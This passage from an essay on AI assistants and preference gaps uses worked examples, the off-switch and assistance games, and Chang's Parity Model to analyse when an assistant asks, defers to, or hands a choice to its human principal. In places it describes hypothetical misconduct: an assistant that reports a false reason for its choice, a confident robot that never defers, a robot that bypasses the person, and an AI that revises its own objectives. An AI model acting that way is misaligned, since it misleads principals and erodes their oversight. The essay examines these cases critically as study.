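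Predicting people's answers perfectly would not be enough to tell genuine incomparability from uncertainty. Suppose people call 100 pairs of options incomparable, but only 30 are genuinely incomparable to them and they are unsure about the other 70. If a model predicts all 100 labels correctly, treating those labels as genuine incomparability would still be wrong in 70 cases. The model's predictions could still be useful as a starting probability, which the assistant would revise after its own principal had answered, received more information and answered again.

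## Why ignorance and a preference gap call for different responses

An assistant that can't tell whether its principal has a preference must still act before the job offers lapse. Asking her may reveal a preference that the assistant doesn't know about, but if she has a preference gap, she has no preference to report and somebody has to choose without one.

### One decision under two diagnoses

Suppose a third offer, C, arrives, and the assistant is considering two utility functions for its principal. Under u1, A is worth 10 points to her and B is worth nothing, and under u2 these values are reversed. C is a compromise worth 6 points under both. Each question takes up time and attention worth 1 point to her.

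First, suppose that only one of these functions is hers, that she knows which, and that the assistant thinks each is equally likely. A and B are then worth 5 on average and C is worth 6, so C is the assistant's best guess. But if it asks her, it can accept whichever job is worth 10, which leaves 9 after subtracting 1 for the question.

Now suppose both functions are hers. They disagree about every pair of jobs, so she answers the same question with "neither", and the point is lost.

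| Action | One function is hers, each equally likely | Both functions are hers (u1, u2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A | 5 | 10, 0 |
| Accept B | 5 | 0, 10 |
| Accept C | 6 | 6, 6 |
| Ask which she prefers, then act | 9 | 5, 5 if the assistant then accepts C |

An assistant that averaged the two functions in both cases would conclude that it had to accept C. That is sound reasoning only when one function is hers, because A's average of 5 is then a forecast of how well the job will suit her. When both functions are hers, the assistant has nothing to forecast. No job is worse than another under both functions, so all three are maximal, and C is not even E-admissible, since it is best under neither. (C would be best if her set also contained an even mixture of u1 and u2.)

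### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant will rarely be sure which case it is in. Let g be the probability that she has a gap, which a two-level model can supply. If she has a preference, asking raises the result from 6 to 10. If she has a gap, asking gains nothing. The question costs 1 either way, so the expected gain from asking is

4(1 − g) − 1,

which is positive while g is below 0.75. An assistant that gives a gap a probability of 10 per cent gains 2.6 points on average by asking, and one that gives it 90 per cent loses 0.6. Two such assistants could make identical forecasts of her forced choices, so the forecasts alone cannot determine whether to ask.

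The threshold depends on how good the best guess already is. If C were worth 9 under both functions, an answer could add at most 1 point, so asking would never be worthwhile.

An answer of "neither" can also reveal the preference gap, a benefit this calculation leaves out. The benefit matters if similar choices will come up again. Suppose the principal will face this choice ten times. An answer that names a job gains 4 points each time, so asking once is worthwhile as long as 40(1 − g) is more than 1, which means g is below 0.975. If she says "neither", the assistant can record that and avoid repeating the question the other nine times.

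Knowing about the gap also lets the assistant offer her the choice. Suppose that when she has a gap, choosing for herself is worth h points more to her than having the assistant choose. If following the question with that offer loses no further points, asking is worthwhile while g is below 3/(4 − h). The threshold rises to about 0.86 when h is 0.5, and asking is always worthwhile when h is above 1. An assistant already sure of the gap could offer her the choice without asking the question first.

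These figures assume that a principal who has a preference knows what it is. If she might not, the probability that she can name a preference has to be high enough to justify asking, which means above 25 per cent in the single-choice example. Someone who hasn't yet worked out her preference needs information or time, and gains as little from the question as someone with a preference gap.

### Two ways to get it wrong

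An assistant that treats a gap as ignorance will take "neither" as a failure to answer and ask again. By the fifth question, the points lost to asking have left C worth only 1 point to her. If the assistant then insists on an answer and she names A, it will conclude that u1 is her utility function. Since B is worth nothing under u1, the assistant may later accept other well-paid jobs without asking, however little free time they leave her. It will have invented a precise trade-off that she never made. If it tells her that it accepted A because she prefers A, that explanation will also be false.

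Wang gives an example of invented precision from engineering. The planning software in a self-driving car usually chooses a path by minimising a single number that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by testing how the car drives, and nobody claims that the result is an ethically defensible way to distribute risk. Wang argues that even experts who agreed completely about values might all think that no exact set of weights is correct. A system that needs exact weights could not represent their view, and further research into what they value would not help. Engineers must still choose some weights so that the car can steer, but they don't have to present those weights as what people really value.

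Wang also thinks that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. This objection is weaker because, as Wang points out, people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to recognise the hard ones.

The opposite error is to treat ignorance as a gap. An assistant may notice that u1 and u2 disagree, decide that neither A nor B is better for the principal, and pick one arbitrarily. If she does have a preference, this pick is worth 5 points on average, whereas asking her one question would have yielded 9. Half the time she ends up with a job worth nothing to her, although she could have named the better one immediately. Accepting C instead limits the average loss to 3 points. The loss may recur if the assistant marks the pair as incomparable and never asks again. If it also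 tells her that neither job is better for her, she may stop looking for a preference that a few more days of thought would have revealed.

In this example, an assistant loses 1 point for asking a needless question and 3 or 4 points for failing to ask when she has a preference. An assistant with no idea whether she has one should therefore ask once. After she has said "neither", asking again is much less useful.

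### Deferring in the assistance game

Benavoli and colleagues study when a robot should consult a person in what they call an assistance game. They build on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In both games, the robot tries to maximise the person's utility without knowing her utility function. In the newer game, the person first sends a message containing some of her preferences, from which the robot learns a probability distribution over her utility functions. The robot then looks for an action that may improve on the status quo. It can carry out the action at once, do nothing, or defer by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off keeps the status quo.

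Suppose C is the status quo, worth 6, and the robot proposes A, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Carrying out A is worth 5 on average, less than keeping C. If the robot defers to a person who judges correctly, she accepts A when it is worth 10 and keeps C when it isn't, for an average of 8. Because she always ends up with the better option, deferring to her can't be worse on average than committing to either one in advance.

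Benavoli and colleagues' Proposition 1 extends this reasoning to people who make mistakes.

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on her mistakes and the robot's uncertainty |

If she makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 7 in the example, which is still more than 6. Deferring remains the best action until her error rate reaches 40 per cent. But if the robot knows that A is worth 10, deferring is worth only 9.2, so the robot should carry out A.

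This is reasonable if the robot knows her utility, but dangerous if it only has a confident estimate. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty, by any of three methods, sometimes did.

Deferring also gives the robot less information than a good question does. In the example, the person can only accept or reject A. If B is the best job for her, she keeps C, and the robot never learns that it should have proposed B. A question about all three jobs would be worth 10 before subtracting the burden of asking, compared with 8 for deferring.

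So far, sending a message has not reduced utility. If it does, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes, because her reply could only confirm what it already knows. An uncertain robot defers to such a person only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the reduction. In the example, this means a reduction of no more than 2 points.

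Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep supervising the robot should not penalise messages. That advice is hard to follow when the messages take up her time. An assistant that put no penalty on questions would also have no reason to stop asking a principal who has a preference gap.

### When the person has several utilities

Benavoli and colleagues show that a principal with a preference gap appears to make mistakes when she is forced to choose. By Proposition 1, a robot that is certain of her utility would then never defer to her. They instead let her leave options unranked, and they give the robot a separate payoff for each of her utilities. One action dominates another if it is better across all the utilities, without trading one off against another. They also assume that she keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better.

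According to their Proposition 5, if the person makes no mistakes in this version of the game, deferring is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If she makes mistakes, deferring is always dominated for a robot that is certain, but whether it is dominated for an uncertain robot depends on the case.

Benavoli and colleagues consider this essentially equivalent to Proposition 1, but "never dominated" is weaker than "required". Suppose the robot knows that both u1 and u2 are hers, C is the status quo, and the robot proposes A. If it defers, she keeps C, which is worth 6 under both functions. If it carries out A without asking, she gets 10 under one and 0 under the other. Neither result dominates, so the proposition allows the robot to consult her but also allows it to carry out A without asking.

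Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot in this position remains undecided and takes no action. Inaction is harmless when the status quo is acceptable, but in the original example both job offers expire tonight, so an assistant that did nothing would lose them both.

The claim about an uncertain robot also appears to need another condition. Its one-line proof applies the averaging argument from Proposition 1 to each utility separately. That argument works only if the person ends up with the higher value on each utility, but she doesn't if she keeps the status quo whenever her utilities conflict.

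Suppose a proposal is equally likely to raise the person's first utility by 10 and lower her second by 1, or to do the reverse. Her utilities conflict in both cases, so she keeps the status quo and deferring to her gains nothing. Acting immediately gains an average of 4.5 on each utility, so it dominates deferring in expected payoffs. The normal distributions that Benavoli and colleagues use can give the same result. If the gains on the two utilities are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, acting immediately gains an average of 1 on each, while deferring gains only about 0.91. A robot that reasoned this way could bypass the person because it expected her to find the choice hard.

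The assumption about the status quo also gives power to whoever sets the status quo. If the principal has a preference gap between jobs A and B, she will keep whichever one the assistant provisionally accepted before proposing the other. The assistant's starting point therefore determines which job she gets, even though she answers honestly in both cases.

If sending a message deducts 1 point, deferring to a principal with a known gap only lowers her score in this game. She keeps C and ends with 5 points under each function, whereas doing nothing would have left her with 6. Her involvement is useful in this game only for the information she supplies and the bad proposals she stops. Any other reason to consult her has to come from the value of her making the choice herself.

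### Giving the principal the choice

Asking the principal requests information about a preference she already has, while handing over lets her make the choice. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues for handing over when options are on a par. She wants designers to build machines that recognise such choices and involve a person when they arise.

In a workshop draft in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) develops this into her Parity Model. Most decision software can recommend the first option, the second, or a coin flip. The Parity Model adds a fourth output, "hard choice".

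In her example, a factory's hiring software finds two leading candidates, Arun and Bing. Arun is more productive, and Bing is a more creative team member. The software labels the choice hard and refers it to the hiring committee, which can respond in two ways.

The committee can commit to productivity by deciding, on the firm's behalf, to treat it as the more important quality. The software then changes its weight for productivity as little as it can to put Arun ahead of Bing while keeping every other ranking it has delivered, and it uses the new weight for later candidates. Alternatively, the committee can drift by choosing Arun for his good qualities without holding that he is the better candidate. The software records that choice but still treats the pair as a hard case.

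Chang holds that a commitment creates new value, so a prediction of what the committee would commit to cannot replace the commitment. She illustrates the danger with a committee that falsely reports a commitment to productivity. The software will then rank a later applicant, Charlie, above another, Delicia, because he is slightly more productive, even though the choice between them is still hard by the committee's actual values.

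| | Asking | Handing over |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal supplies | Information about her preference | A choice |
| Can an accurate prediction replace her? | Yes, if she would only have reported the same preference | No, on Chang's view |
| What the assistant should record if she names A | That she prefers A | That she chose A, and a preference only if she has formed one |

Distinguishing commitment from drift is useful even to someone who doubts that commitments create value. Take the earlier principal whose weights on pay ran from 0.4 to 0.6, with A ranked ahead of B at weights above 0.5. The assistant should remove the weights of 0.5 and below if she reveals that she preferred A all along, or if she now commits to pay strongly enough to prefer A. Accepting a job like B last year was a mistake only in the first case. If she merely drifts into A, the assistant should leave the weights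 alone. A system that treats every choice as evidence of a preference cannot make these distinctions.

Chang acknowledges that the model is difficult to build. Engineers are working on versions that use the philosopher Kit Fine's mathematics to represent approximate differences in value between options. Chang also allows that a model with a fourth output could be useful even if parity is the wrong explanation of hard choices.

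The model still depends on recognising which choices are hard, but mistakes do fairly little harm when the assistant hands over the choice. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the principal has a preference gap and offers her the choice, she can still take the job she prefers. In the running example, she gets 9 points after the deduction for the message, the same as if the assistant had asked. The mistake does harm later if the assistant records her choice as arbitrary and ignores the preference behind it. A principal who is in doubt is worse off, because she may choose at once when a little more information would have settled the question.

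Based on *Human in the Loop!*, Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify what kind of AI she means or explain why a machine must recognise hard choices at all. He also thinks her definition of a hard choice, which depends on reasons for action, is a poor standard for systems that do not respond to reasons. Finally, he finds no constructive proposal in her work, though the Parity Model provides at least an outline of one.

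The most practical disagreement is about how often to involve a person. Wang quotes Chang's view that in hard choices "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". He replies that a self-driving car may face many hard choices in a single journey, and that returning them all to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause accidents. He expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Chang accepts that her model may be too slow for some applications, but thinks that a field full of hard cases is not well suited to AI.

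People can sometimes make the hard choice in advance by choosing a rule. In the liver transplant study that Wang describes, for example, each policy ranks patients automatically whenever an organ arrives. A principal could likewise decide once how her assistant should handle conflicts between pay and free time. The assistant would then interrupt her less often, although she cannot anticipate every conflict.

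### Whether the assistant may simply pick

One could object that a preference gap gives the assistant no reason to consult anyone. If the principal's values rank neither A nor B below the other, she has no complaint about the outcome whichever one the assistant accepts, so it can pick either and save her the trouble of choosing.

Wang agrees about minor choices. He thinks it is entirely appropriate to choose arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but that a coin toss would often be unfitting for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced.

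Chang is stricter. She holds that when options are on a par, flipping a coin is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options compare. Being short of time can still justify it. She thinks a coin toss is always intrinsically permissible when options are incomparable, the relevant concept is vague, or the chooser is uncertain. Her draft also notes that under uncertainty it can always be rational in principle to get more information, so an uncertain assistant may still have reason to ask before tossing a coin.

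Chang's rule permits a coin toss between incomparable options but not between options on a par. An assistant would have trouble following it, because the principal's rankings look the same in both cases. Wang's criterion is easier to apply, because the principal can tell the assistant which choices matter to her. She may be happy for it to pick a holiday but want to choose her own job.

Even when picking is acceptable, the assistant must be careful how it picks. Suppose both u1 and u2 are hers. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 on average under each function, while C is worth 6 under each. She therefore prefers C to the coin toss, although she does not prefer C to A or to B. An assistant that would otherwise toss a coin between A and B should choose C.

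The assistant also has to remember what it picked. Suppose she has no preference between B and either A or the better-paid A+. The assistant might accept A+, switch to B, and later switch to A. Neither switch goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with a job she considers worse than the one she started with.

Wang also discusses the possibility that an AI system could resolve a hard choice by revising its own objectives until it has a preference. He thinks this might matter if we ever want to hold such systems accountable, because a random pick breaks the connection between an agent's internal states and what it does. But he warns that it could make the system's goals diverge from ours and let it decide trade-offs that perhaps people should decide. The appeal is hard to see for an assistant with one principal, because she would still have no preference after the assistant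 formed its own.

### One message for both cases

An assistant that can't tell ignorance from a preference gap can send one message that works for both. In it, the assistant asks whether she prefers one of the jobs and says that "neither" and "I don't know yet" are acceptable answers. It adds that if she doesn't name a job, she can choose one anyway, ask for more information, take more time, or leave the choice to the assistant.

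A principal who knows her preference can state it, one with a preference gap can make the choice herself, and one who is in doubt can ask for whatever might resolve it. The assistant does not have to work out which case applies before messaging her, and the message may take her no longer to answer than a plain question.

The assistant should ask the principal whether she has a preference before offering her a choice, because she may form one while deciding. After she chooses, it can ask whether it should decide similar cases the same way. If she says yes, it has a reason to change her weights. If she says no, it should record only the choice. This lets the assistant distinguish a commitment from drifting without knowing whether the options were on a par.

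The main risk is that a principal will answer "neither" to avoid thinking. People in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment rarely declined to rank gambles, but they had a financial reason to answer carefully. A busy principal may decline more often. The assistant can reduce this risk by explaining what depends on her answer, for example that without a careful one it might accept a job worth far less to her.

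After she has said "neither", the assistant still has to decide how long to keep looking for a preference. Suppose it thinks doubt and a gap are equally likely. A trial day at one of the companies subtracts 1 point, and if she is in doubt, it has a 60 per cent chance of showing her which job is worth 10. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.6 × 4, or 1.2 points, which is more than the point lost, so the trial is worthwhile. If it doesn't settle the matter, the probability of doubt falls to about 29 per cent. A second trial with the same chance of success would gain only about 0.7 points, so the assistant should stop there, even though it still isn't sure that she has a gap.

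If she does not reply before the offers lapse, the assistant can accept C, the job with the highest average score. If only one of the two functions is hers, C is the best guess. If both are hers, no other job beats C under both, because such a job would also have a higher average. E-admissibility would exclude C, but the unanimity rule allows it. The assistant can therefore make the same choice under either diagnosis, provided it does not record C as her preference. When she returns, it should tell her that it chose C because it had not heard from her, and ask about her preference if similar choices are likely.
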